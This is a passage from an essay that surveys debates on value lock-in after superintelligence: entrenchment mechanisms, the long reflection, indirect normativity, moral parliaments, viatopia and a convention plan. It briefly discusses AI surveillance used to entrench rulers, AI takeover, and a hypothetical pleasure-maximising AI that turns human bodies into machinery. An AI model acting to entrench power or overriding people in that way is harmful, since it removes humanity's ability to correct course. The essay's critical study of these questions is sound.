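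If the copies still disagreed, a cautious institution could settle for a mediocre but safe decision and keep its AIs away from the question in future. It could even halt philosophy or technological progress. Incoherent values could then last because nobody was allowed to reflect on them. This feature of the scheme is alarming for the governance problem because the surest way to preserve a controller's values is to prevent the thinking that might improve them.

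Preventing a rebellion looks easier. The institution could assign a loyal AI to watch each person, which would take relatively few resources in a world with far more AIs than people. These AIs might need to watch only for attempts to build weapons of mass destruction, set up a rival power or escape into unclaimed space.

All of this could be done with AI at roughly the human level. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build it. They are most confident that it could last for millions of years on Earth, because a society could stagnate completely and still survive that long. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They also warn that constantly resetting and testing AIs could be a moral catastrophe if the AIs have moral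 status.

### Other ways for values to last

**Rulers might not die.** MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. It is unclear how much difference immortality would make. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged. Most dictators seem to lose power in other ways before they die of old age, so immortality would matter most to a ruler who had already dealt with coups and invasions.

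**Rulers could design their successors and subjects.** Most future minds will probably be AIs, and their makers will choose what the AIs want. A dictator could create subjects who all sincerely approve of him, and he would then have no need to spy on them. Moral progress could also stop in a democracy if it depends partly on young people growing up with different views from their parents, because parents and companies could make sure that new minds share the accepted views of the day.

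**People might permanently fix their own beliefs.** A believer could choose to become permanently certain of their religion, or a party member could prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. Everyone else could face strong social pressure to acquire an unshakeable horror of whatever their community condemns.

**There might be no outside rivals.** A world government would face no other countries that could defeat it or cause its members to lose faith in it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

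Several powers could also coexist for ever if defence were much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this is more likely than not between star systems, though he isn't confident. An invader would have to cross light years of space, probably in full view, and the defenders could surround their system with dust, which would hit a ship moving near light speed with great force. Whoever first acquired a star system might keep it indefinitely. Ideas could still spread between systems, so secure borders wouldn't be enough to keep anyone's values fixed.

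### Lock-in escape velocity

A government doesn't need all of this technology from the start. Suppose the leaders of a new world government can make themselves secure for 10 years, use those years to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone can build a permanent institution.

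But longer and longer terms aren't enough to make a regime permanent. If h(t) is the risk of losing power per year at time t, the chance of still being in power at time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

The regime has some chance of lasting forever only if the total risk over all time is finite. As MacAskill notes, this requires h(t), the risk at time t, to fall faster than 1/t. The table applies the formula to three made-up regimes. Consecutive terms of 10, 20 and 40 years end after 70 years in total. If the terms keep doubling, the tenth ends after about 10,000 years.

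| Risk of losing power | Still in power after 70 years | After about 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every decade | 48% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 10% in each term, with terms doubling in length | 73% | 35% | 0% |
| 10% in the first term, then halving as terms double | 83% | 81% | 81% |

The second regime does what the example describes and may last an extremely long time, but it still falls eventually. To reach the third row, the rulers have to plan further ahead and also become safer with each term.

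### Lock-in without a plan

Permanent control can arise without anyone wanting it. For example, a government might respond to an engineered pandemic by placing AI inspectors in every laboratory for five years and, to prevent tampering, making them impossible to reprogram without the cabinet's approval. If dangerous technology has become cheaper when the five years are up, a new government might renew the scheme and extend it to private computers. A later one might extend it to conversations about evading the inspectors. Each step would have a sensible justification, but after thirty years nobody could organise an opposition without the cabinet knowing.

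The speed of an intelligence explosion would make such measures more tempting. If AI packed decades of upheaval into a few years, leaders might need far more stable institutions just to stay alive and in office for a normal lifetime. Once they had built those institutions, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

Values could even become fixed by default. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is plausible if new inventions stop arriving, people stop dying, AI is easy to align with any goal, and AIs with different goals are equally good at gaining power. They also point out that a society with the same nonzero chance of entering a stable state every year will almost certainly enter one eventually. At a hypothetical rate of 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% within a thousand years and over 99.99% within ten thousand.

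### Do long-run effects wash out?

The main objection to worrying about lock-in is that the effects of anything people do now will "wash out", meaning that after some point they make no predictable difference to how well things go. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* describes a version in which the far future is astronomically important but may be so hard to predict that what people should do depends mainly on nearer effects.

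The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. He argues that nobody can be justified in believing that anything they do now will have a non-negligible good influence a billion years from now, because it is too easy to tell plausible stories on both sides. For example, if humans died out peacefully, the descendants of dolphins or bonobos might build a gentler civilisation that lasted longer than ours would have. Schwitzgebel doesn't endorse this story, but he doubts that anyone can weigh it against the usual ones.

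He also argues that small risks add up. Suppose people locked in good values, with only a 1% chance per million years that something would undo them. The chance that those values would last a billion years would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, as in the first row of the table, whereas the idea of escape velocity is that the risk could keep falling. We can't settle which is right from history, because no human institution is even ten thousand years old. Schwitzgebel gives two reasons to expect failure. A rigid system might not cope with unforeseen problems, and creative future people probably wouldn't stay bound by our values. The second reason is weaker if rulers can design those people. He accepts that actions now could have good or bad effects lasting a thousand years, long enough to make a bad constitution a disaster.

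MacAskill's reply begins with extinction, which many people treat as the one event whose effects can't fade over time. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation is more than 50%. If none did, there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Taking both figures as exactly half, the chance that this region stays empty is only 25%. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, so anyone who thinks it matters for the very long run needs a view about which civilisations are better. So does anyone who thinks the same about preventing an AI takeover, since the AIs would probably build a civilisation of their own. MacAskill sees no strong reason to trust these judgements but refuse to compare a world led by the United States with one led by China.

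He also argues that constant change in the past doesn't mean change will continue. History could be like a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. Death, invention and conquest have kept the world changing, and technology could end all three.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a post on the EA Forum, grants that some effects could persist but objects that MacAskill gives no evidence that we can predict how they would change the value of the future. For example, immortal rulers might learn from their mistakes and become much wiser than mortal ones. The objection is too strong when applied to dictatorship, because MacAskill does give reasons to expect a bad result: dictators are more likely than most people to be sadistic, they needn't listen to criticism, and nobody with different values is left to trade with them. It is fairer when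 applied to permanently secure borders, since he leaves open whether their result would be good or bad.

### Would a third of the future be settled this century?

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. If the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If events this century shifted the odds to 79% against 21%, in either direction, the variance would fall by about a third, to 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 0.17. The expected variance would also fall by a third if there were a one-in-three chance that events this century settled the outcome completely and otherwise left the odds unchanged. A controller therefore can't infer from the estimate whether to expect a gradual narrowing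 or a single decisive moment.

MacAskill supports the figure with a chain of judgements rather than a calculation. He starts from forecasts on the website Metaculus, which in August 2025 gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In a summary of the essay, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at more than one in three. He expects an explosion to leave one country or alliance far ahead of the rest, with the means and the motive to protect its position.

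MacAskill also cites history to show that people who can entrench their values usually try. Mary I of England burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed the Mass. These examples are good evidence that rulers try, but Mary's Catholic restoration collapsed after she died, five years into her reign, so they are poor evidence that rulers succeed. MacAskill would answer that technology can remove obstacles such as death. The estimate therefore depends much more on whether the new mechanisms would work than on any historical pattern.

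Holden Karnofsky, a leading proponent of the case, conceded in *Weak point in "Most important century"* (2021) that his main discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Two years later, *AGI and Lock-in* supplied much of the missing detail, but it covered what is feasible rather than what is likely.

### Critics who doubt that lock-in would last

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) points out that living for ever doesn't keep anyone's values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". He doubts that AI could keep its values separate from everything else it learns, and that a single power could take over the world quickly enough to impose them. He also expects that any power that succeeded would meet alien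 competitors in about a billion years.

The comparison with firms is a weaker objection than it looks, because a firm can't restore its founder from a saved copy. The comparison with software is stronger, because old programs usually stop working when the systems around them change, not because their code has decayed. A perfectly preserved AI could likewise become useless in a world its designers didn't foresee. An institution could avoid this by stopping the world from changing, but it would have to give up much of what a dominant power might want.

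*AGI and Lock-in* says that an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create and arm it. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) objects that this amounts to assuming near world peace. He has found a real gap between showing that lock-in is feasible and showing that it will happen, but agreement isn't the only route to lock-in. A single power might win outright, or a country might impose lock-in at home and hold its territory.

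Schliesser also complains that MacAskill treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that keep many values alive. Writing, for instance, is a technology that greatly increased the variety of ideas. MacAskill compares the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when rival philosophies flourished. Schliesser observes that this was also the Warring States period, and that different values survive more easily without an empire.

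A reader of MacAskill's summary asked what would happen if several immortal institutions with conflicting values fought one another. Natural selection might then shape the future, as it shaped life on Earth. If defence is easy, the institutions may have little reason to fight. If it isn't, no single institution is sure to last, but competition might still favour one narrow set of values that nobody chose.

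### Rules that prevent lock-in

Leaving everything open is also risky, because the most ruthless group might win and then close off every alternative. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* calls this problem the "lock-in paradox," because people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a thorough lock-in of values.

Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates how dangerous this is, because a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to protect centuries of reflection, is also strong enough to impose its own values. Hanson accepts that competition might eventually make everyone's values alike, but guesses that a central regulator would do it much faster.

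Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few approved ones, such as voting or moral reflection. Somebody has to choose those sources, and that choice would be very hard to undo. For example, if voting were the only approved source, the society could never learn from a minority that was right.

Protecting open-mindedness also requires hard decisions about people who don't want it. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill's advice that if lock-in will happen anyway, people should push for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory", and objects that he pays too little attention to conscience. A religious community might, for example, want to make its children permanently certain of its faith. Forbidding this overrides the parents' consciences, but allowing it creates people whose minds no argument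 could change about their faith, and some of them may later hold power.

### When a constitution keeps options open

A binding constitution is most likely to keep options open if it forbids irreversible acts and leaves other questions to later generations. For example, a ban on claiming distant galaxies before the world has agreed how to share them would postpone the decision. A clause dividing the galaxies equally among today's states would settle the question permanently, though it might look fairer than a ban.

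The content of a permanent clause matters too. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, which protects Germans' ability to change most other things. The United States constitution originally forbade any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. That clause expired, but an AI enforcing a similar one with no expiry date might never let anybody remove it.

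A right to amend the constitution is also worthless if nobody will ever want to use it. A government that designed its voters to agree with it could hold honest elections indefinitely and never lose. To keep change a real possibility, a constitution would need to limit how the powerful shape new minds, and perhaps how people alter their own.

Expiry dates are a simpler safeguard. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should end unless people renew them, especially where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with the rights of AIs. He cites Intelsat as a precedent, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and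 brought those into force four years later. The interim agreements helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

Renewal also has problems. MacAskill notes that rivals might spend huge resources competing for influence whenever an agreement came up for renewal. Jefferson's argument is also weaker if people never die, though MacAskill suspects that over long enough periods we should treat a person's later self as someone else. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) hopes that a brief agreement to stop and think could lead to longer ones. For example, a global convention with one month to write a constitution could adopt a temporary one that lasts a year, then renegotiate it. A reader, Jacob Watts, replied that this could equally describe a world sliding into lock-in, first for a month and then for a year.

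## Choosing a procedure before choosing a future

Whoever first controls a superintelligence can put off deciding what to do with the universe. The 2021 post that named the governance problem argues that the immediate question is how to make that decision. A controller who has no idea what a near-best future looks like can still succeed by handing the decision to a person, institution or AI that will find out.

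### A chain of delegation

The post calls a near-optimal final use of superintelligence "level 0". A controller could reach level 0 by specifying exactly what the AI should do, telling it what to maximise, or telling it how to work out what to maximise. At level 1, the controller hands control to a system that will almost certainly choose a level 0 use and carry it out without wasting much time or many resources. At level 2, the controller hands control to a system that hands control to a level 1 system, and so on.

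Suppose a president asks a legislature to call a world convention, the convention sets up a century of public debate, and the debate ends in instructions to the AI. If all of that goes well, the president has acted at level 3. The post adds that the level numbers themselves matter little, as long as the chain ends in something great.

The words "almost certainly" matter more as the chain gets longer. If each handover has a 95% chance of going well (a made-up figure), a chain of three succeeds 86% of the time and a chain of ten only 60%. Going slowly loses much less, since a delay of a million years puts only about 0.02% of the galaxies we could otherwise reach out of range.

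According to the post, any procedure must be politically feasible and likely to choose well. These requirements often conflict. A referendum next month would be easy to defend in public but would probably choose badly. A council of moral philosophers with absolute power might choose better, though even that is doubtful, and almost nobody would agree to such a council. The post also suggests that feasibility will probably depend on what sounds respectable just before the intelligence explosion.

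### The long reflection

The best-known proposal, the long reflection, is for humanity to make itself safe and then take a very long time to think. The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, describes a version in which civilisation would spend "perhaps tens of thousands of years" working out what is ultimately of value before doing anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). MacAskill once imagined ten billion people debating the question for 10,000 years. In Ord's *The Precipice*, the long reflection is the second of three stages, after humanity has escaped the danger of extinction and before it sets out to achieve its potential.

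In a reply to Wei Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord said that nobody would be in charge of the long reflection. He sees it as a continuation of the messy process of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society that has improved people's morals over the last three thousand years. He would be cautious about giving it a formal structure, because a formal process could get stuck. Ideally, he would allow thousands of years for it.

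He also said he meant the long reflection to come *before* superintelligence, and that he thinks MacAskill did too. Meanwhile, people would build narrower and safer tools, like Wikipedia and theorem-proving software. This version of the long reflection is a reason for nobody to control a superintelligence yet. A government that already had one could still adopt a version of the idea by using the AI for medicine and defence but not letting anyone use it to settle the galaxy.

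#### Would it need a world government?

Hanson (2021) objects in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices, each harmless, push in the same direction and within a few decades add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Nobody decided that cities should depend on cars, for example. Preventing nuclear war or a pandemic means stopping a few exceptional events, but preventing all practically irreversible change for centuries would require a government to supervise nearly everything. Hanson also expects people who grew up in a static world of debate to consider it ideal. If ending the long reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

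Ord calls this a straw man. He says neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed a ban on all new technology, only a delay for radical choices such as building superintelligence or scattering humanity across the galaxy. That is a much smaller demand, but enforcing it would still require somebody to watch every large computing centre and every spacecraft capable of leaving the solar system, for thousands of years, and stop anyone who broke the rules. A body with that much power would be close to the singleton that the long reflection was meant to give people time to consider.

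The narrower version also faces the objection that it differs little from what liberal societies already do. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend markets and democracy as the best way to manage even the very distant future. They point out that an economy growing at 3% a year becomes more than 360 times as large in 200 years, so a society that wanted to reflect for 200 years before such a transformation would have to stop even modest growth. If it let growth continue, they ask what would be new, since liberal societies have been arguing about values and revising their conclusions for centuries. Ord's description fits this second case almost exactly. He adds to ordinary history only a delay on a few irreversible acts, so the case for the long reflection is mostly a case for that delay.

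#### Is it possible, and would anyone want it?

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) argues that people couldn't get to the long reflection without first making the choices it was meant to examine. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government. Making the debaters wiser might require enhancing their brains. People might agree to wait 10,000 years only if they expected to live to see the result, which would require extending human life drastically. Each of these changes could make the best future unattainable before the reflection began.

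This is a serious problem for the three-stage plan, and Ord concedes that eliminating every trap before reflecting is a simplification. But some early choices are easier to undo than others. States can leave a treaty on nuclear weapons, whereas nobody can recall a fleet of self-replicating probes that left a thousand years ago. A sensible plan would use the most reversible measures that keep people safe, and accept that it won't prevent every mistake.

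Stocker also expects somebody to cheat. If the first group to settle the galaxy gains more than it would by waiting, it has a selfish reason to go early, and everyone who knows this has a reason to go earlier still. He concludes that the chance of completing the reflection would be zero, or that only authoritarian institutions could save it. The first conclusion is too strong, because it assumes that other people couldn't detect or punish a launch and that enough people want galaxies for themselves. But those enforcing the wait would have to stop every attempt for 10,000 years.

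By Stocker's count, the delay would also require 500 generations to give up technologies they could have enjoyed, for the sake of descendants further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. He quotes the Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who thought that an infinitely remote goal is a deception and that workers deserve at least their wages. The strength of this objection depends on what the delay forbids. It is stronger against a ban on superintelligence, which could leave dying patients without a cure, than against a ban on leaving the solar system, which would barely affect most people.

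#### Would it find anything?

Stocker also argues that the exercise would be pointless. He thinks philosophers do their best work under the pressure of particular events, so ten thousand quiet years might produce less than we expect. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay on the EA Forum, raises the related worry that restrictions on physical progress could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. Debaters might also excuse whatever made their own society possible, as Aristotle excused slavery. And there may be no single answer to find, since no city could fully have both the broad political participation of Athens and the discipline of Sparta.

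If good things conflict in this way, a long debate won't produce a single plan for the universe. But it could help people agree on how to divide the universe, and it could expose errors like Aristotle's. Both would greatly help a controller who would otherwise act on current opinions.

Wei Dai doubts the method for another reason. He believes people are too flawed to think well, however long they have, whereas the phrase "long reflection" suggests that they only need more time. In his view, they are bad at philosophy and don't know it, flattery and clever arguments easily lead them astray, and much of what they call morality is a contest for status. He wants a "long self-correction" in which people fix these flaws before building anything extremely powerful, and nobody gets the power to derail the process. His main ground for hope is that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress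 on such problems over a very long time.

Ord replied that he endorses both ideas and sees them as parts of the same thing. He and Wei Dai still disagree about the order. Wei Dai thinks humanity can't be secure until most of the correction is complete, because flawed people could lock in a mistake early on or stop too soon out of overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Three thousand years of progress is some evidence for Ord's view, although nobody in that period had a superintelligence that could help them make a mistake permanent.

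On the two tests, the long reflection could plausibly lead to a good choice if people avoid the traps, but the 10,000-year version would be hard to carry out. A version that only bans a short list of irreversible acts would be somewhat more feasible.

### Indirect normativity

A much faster option is to let the AI do the reflecting. Stocker cites estimates that all human thought so far amounts to about 10³⁶ computations and that a planet-sized computer could do 10⁴² a second, enough to repeat all of that thought in a millionth of a second.

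Indirect normativity means giving an AI a way to work out what to aim for, instead of specifying the aim directly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that because a superintelligence would be more likely than we are to be right on most subjects, we should leave as much of this question to it as we can. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed the most famous version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004).

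In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend who knows this gives him box B. "Extrapolating" someone's volition does the same thing on a far larger scale, by working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become the person they hope to be, and had matured alongside everyone else. The AI would do this for all of humanity and act only where the extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier for objections to block an action than for agreement to permit it. The procedure could also replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes favoured a different one.

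One attraction of extrapolation is that enemies could agree to it. Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a member of the Swedish Humanist Association. Neither would accept the other's utopia or be happy with a compromise in which girls go to school for a few years. But each believes that better-informed people would agree with him, so both could agree to abide by the extrapolation. This agreement depends on both men being confident, and at least one of them is wrong. It might also collapse once the AI announced the answer, so they would have to bind themselves beforehand.

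Extrapolating everyone's wishes would let everyone decide in principle, but in practice a lot depends on who chooses whose wishes to include. Bostrom asks whether to include children, people with severe dementia, animals and digital minds. If digital minds count equally with people, a company could change the result by making more of them.

The AI could instead aim directly at whatever is morally right. Bostrom points out that if the right thing is to maximise pleasure, the AI might turn all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into machinery for producing pleasure. He would rather keep one galaxy for humanity and give up the rest. A compromise is for the AI to choose the morally permissible action that best fits humanity's extrapolated volition, but this protects people only if sparing them is morally permissible.

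#### When the method goes wrong

If people's extrapolated wishes hardly overlap, an AI following coherent extrapolated volition would do very little, which is safe but leaves the governance problem unsolved. Optimists and pessimists about a well-advised controller disagreed over this same question of whether wishes would converge.

The procedure's failure is easier to notice if the extrapolation distorts the values it starts from. A commenter on Wei Dai's post compared reflection to factorising an enormous number. After a century of honest computing, you might have found only the factors 2 and 7, and a hypnotist could then convince you that the answer is 2 × 2. Even the best method you know can miss part of the answer or accept a false one. Another commenter objected that values, unlike numbers, may have no right answer apart from the process that produces them. This is Carlsmith's problem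 again, and it doesn't make reflection any safer from manipulation.

The first commenter's remedy was to avoid pushing any set of values to its limit. An AI could begin with changes nearly everyone accepts, such as ending poverty, and leave the rest of the universe alone for now. This is slower than indirect normativity but leaves a chance to notice mistakes.

Bostrom also considers letting people preview the result before the AI acts. That would catch a disaster, but the right answer might look just as strange to a human reviewer as a wrong one. And a controller who can reject results until a pleasing one appears is still making the decision.

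Goldstein and Salib imagine an AI that completes millions of years of reflection in an hour and reaches conclusions that almost nobody accepts. Society would then have to choose between forcing people to obey the AI, which is illiberal, and letting it argue its case in public like anyone else, in which case it may persuade hardly anybody. Indirect normativity achieves more the further its answer is from present opinion, but people are also less likely to adopt such an answer. A single controller could impose it anyway. In a democracy, indirect normativity looks more feasible as a source of advice than as a way to govern.

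### A moral parliament

A controller who doesn't trust any one method of finding the truth may still have to act while unsure. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Toby Newberry and Toby Ord develop an idea that Bostrom sketched in 2009. The controller imagines a parliament and gives each moral theory seats in proportion to how likely it seems to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the controller does what the parliament decides.

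A theory with 51% of the seats would win every vote under majority rule. Newberry and Ord therefore favour "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning. This gives small delegations something to bargain with and large ones a reason to make a deal instead of risking the lottery.

Suppose a controller is 60% confident that what happens in distant galaxies matters most, and 40% confident that what happens to animals on Earth matters most. The controller faces two decisions. The table uses made-up numbers to show how much would be gained in each decision by following each view, judged by that view's own standards.

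| Decision | Gain for the galaxy view | Gain for the animal view |
|---|---|---|
| What to do with distant galaxies | 10 | 1 |
| How to treat animals on Earth | 1 | 10 |

With majority rule, the galaxy view gets all 11 of its points and the animal view gets none. If the lottery settles both decisions, the galaxy view gets 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 points on average and the animal view gets 0.4 × 11 = 4.4. If the delegations agree beforehand that each will decide the issue it cares about most, each gets 10. Both prefer this deal to the lottery, and they can reach it without deciding how many points on one view are worth a point on the other. In the earlier example, that comparison could reverse a controller's choice between the safer and riskier options.

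This is moral trade between the theories one person takes seriously, and it has the same limits as trade between people, including the danger of threats. The results also depend on how the controller counts theories. If ten versions of utilitarianism each get the number of seats that one version deserved, utilitarianism will dominate the parliament.

A moral parliament is politically easy because a controller can consult one privately, without a treaty or a pause. It is less useful for finding the right answer, because it can represent only the views the controller has already thought of, with the weight the controller already gives them. A fanatic who is certain of one religion will give that religion every seat. So a moral parliament works best after a period of reflection, to settle the questions that remain open, and is a poor substitute for the reflection itself.

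Real people could also hold the seats, with each moral outlook represented in proportion to its support in the world. The controller's own confidence would then no longer decide the outcome, but people would fight over the seats as they fight over elections now.

### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one example of a "viatopia", which *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) defines as an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. The word means "by way of this place". People can aim for a viatopia without knowing what the best future is, just as a teenager who doesn't know what career they want can still see that a good education would help.

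MacAskill contrasts it with two other attitudes. Utopians pick an ideal society and try to build it, and their descendants have usually found the ideal appalling. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problems one by one. He thinks this won't be enough when many huge problems arrive together and someone has to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for wiser decisions.

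His provisional list starts with things that are useful whatever a society wants: wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction. It should keep many futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, arrange debates so that better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these conditions. A viatopia is a set of conditions under which many people, rather than anyone in particular, decide where society goes. They might decide quite soon, since superintelligence could fit a great deal of thinking into a short time.

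The commenter David Mathers asked why we should be any better at describing viatopia than we have been at describing utopia. The first half of MacAskill's list is a decent answer, because people with very different goals can agree that plagues and wars are bad for all of them. The second half is harder to defend. Wei Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most people have neither the ability nor the philosophical tradition to reflect well. He thinks a solution may require a breakthrough in understanding how philosophy should work, one convincing enough that everyone accepts it. Mathers also pointed out that the essay didn't mention the concentration of power or wealth, which is a strange omission if the purpose is to keep many futures open.

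#### Markets as a route to viatopia

Another commenter suggested that markets might already be the best path to viatopia. If governments broke up monopolies and taxed harmful side effects, a good future could emerge without anyone designing it. Ord replied that the economic theorems behind this idea are weaker than people think. Even a perfect market guarantees only an outcome where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which could mean one person living in splendour and 8 billion in misery. A society may first have to redistribute wealth on a huge scale to reach a *good* outcome of this kind. The commenter agreed that redistribution was essential.

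Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that elections, the separation of powers and individual rights are the main protection against anyone locking in their values. This is a good argument against seeking a clever replacement for institutions that already correct some of their own mistakes. It helps less with the distant galaxies, because markets give people what they are willing to pay for. On moral views where value consists of something else, a perfectly efficient market could produce almost nothing of value.

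#### The trouble with a threshold

In a footnote, MacAskill defines viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib test this definition with two strategies. In the first, a small group of people with good morals seizes power and ends democracy. This has a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the best feasible outcome. In the second, a liberal society continues, with a certain value of 45%. The coup's expected value is 0.2 × 50% = 10%, far less than 45%, but only the coup could produce a viatopia.

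Anyone who maximised only the chance of reaching a viatopia would back the coup. This is a good reason not to use viatopia as a rule for making decisions, and MacAskill doesn't have to use it that way. He calls it a "north star", and a controller can aim for it while still comparing particular plans by their expected value. MacAskill also counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so someone who thinks a benevolent dictatorship is a bad way to reach viatopia can rate that outcome lower.

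Viatopia is the easiest of the four proposals to accept, partly because it is the least specific. Nobody can judge whether it meets the test of choosing well until someone specifies who may vote, what they may vote on, and who stops the losers from ignoring the result.

### Starting with a month

MacAskill answers the problem of feasibility by starting small. He hopes that a short period of careful thought can lead to a longer one, just as a short hold on power becomes a longer one in the process behind "lock-in escape velocity".

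His first example is a pause. As the intelligence explosion begins, the leading country stops frontier AI development for one month. It can do this alone and still keep its lead. At the end of the month, its leaders may decide they need another, and then a few more. They would choose the length of each extension with much more knowledge than anyone has today, and with better AI advice.

His second example is the one-month constitutional convention that could adopt a temporary constitution and meet again. Representatives of every country would decide questions such as who owns resources in space and what rights AIs have. They might finish within months if they were willing to rely on AI advisers, but they might need thousands of years if they insisted on doing all the thinking themselves. They could also reflect more deeply as time went on, because leaders who reflected a little might realise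 how much more they had to think about.

Jacob Watts, who objected that each longer interval is itself a partial lock-in, also questioned why the intervals should lengthen at all. A ruler entrenching his power wants the same thing at every step, but delegates who have spent a month thinking may have changed their minds about whether to continue. If each one-month extension has an 80% chance of approval (a made-up figure), the average pause lasts five months, and only about 9% of pauses last a year. For the pauses to grow from a month to a century, MacAskill has to assume that reflection makes people want more of it, so that each extension makes the next one more likely.

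The severity of the partial lock-in depends on the temporary rules. For example, a one-year constitution that gives a single agency control of every AI might leave nobody able to renegotiate it.

Another reader, OscarD, argued that people who want rapid progress will oppose a one-month pause as if it were a much longer one, because they will hear that its supporters hope it will last. He didn't think supporters should hide their hopes. An automatic end date might reassure opponents, but only if they believed nobody would extend it at the last minute.

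#### The convention plan of 2026

In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, MacAskill (2026) combines the two examples into one plan. Experts would agree in advance on signs that an intelligence explosion was starting, including AI test results, investment and economic statistics, and a panel would decide when it had started. The United States would promise beforehand to pause frontier development for a month at that point and host a convention. Other countries could attend if they verifiably paused too and didn't steal the leading country's models. The delegates would draft treaties on AI development, new weapons, space, digital minds, and how to protect democracy once a government no longer needs human soldiers.

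The plan's main advantage is its timing. If the convention meets too early, politicians won't take it seriously and AI advice won't be good enough. If it meets too late, one country may already be far enough ahead to ignore everyone else. MacAskill thinks the plan suits an intelligence explosion that takes months or a few years and has a leader more than a month ahead of its rivals. In a faster one, the important decisions might be made before the delegates meet.

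One objection is that the United States would have little reason to pause if it could win everything by pressing on. MacAskill replies that a pause would make rivals less likely to steal American models, cut off supplies or attack, and that American leaders might fear what an intelligence explosion would do to them. A sceptic on the EA Forum worried that the panel might trigger a pause by announcing an explosion that wasn't happening, or that everyone might wait for a dramatic moment that never came and neglect dangers that were building up gradually.

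The two tests conflict again in this plan. MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say, because it probably wouldn't agree to the convention otherwise. He says it also had the final say on the UN Charter, almost all of which it wrote. This makes the convention more feasible, but it also makes the quality of the decision depend heavily on one government, which is the situation the convention was supposed to improve. MacAskill says he doesn't currently plan to continue this line of research.

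### Does the designer decide the result?

A controller who delegates a decision can still determine the outcome by choosing the procedure. Suppose three equal groups vote on how to use a galaxy. The first prefers forests, then cities, then computers. The second prefers cities, then computers, then forests. The third prefers computers, then forests, then cities. In votes between two options, forests beat cities, cities beat computers, and computers beat forests, each by two groups to one. A controller who wants computers can hold the vote between forests and cities first, then put the winner, forests, against computers. Changing the order could make forests or cities win instead.

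The other procedures also give someone a power like the chair's. Somebody chooses whose volition the AI extrapolates, how many seats each theory gets, and which acts a long reflection forbids. In an extreme case that Goldstein and Salib describe, a democracy gives every AI a vote, and whoever can afford the most computing power can create the most voters. They suggest limiting the total share of votes that AIs can hold, or denying the vote to AIs that only do what their owners want. Those rules might be wise, but they would also favour some groups over others.

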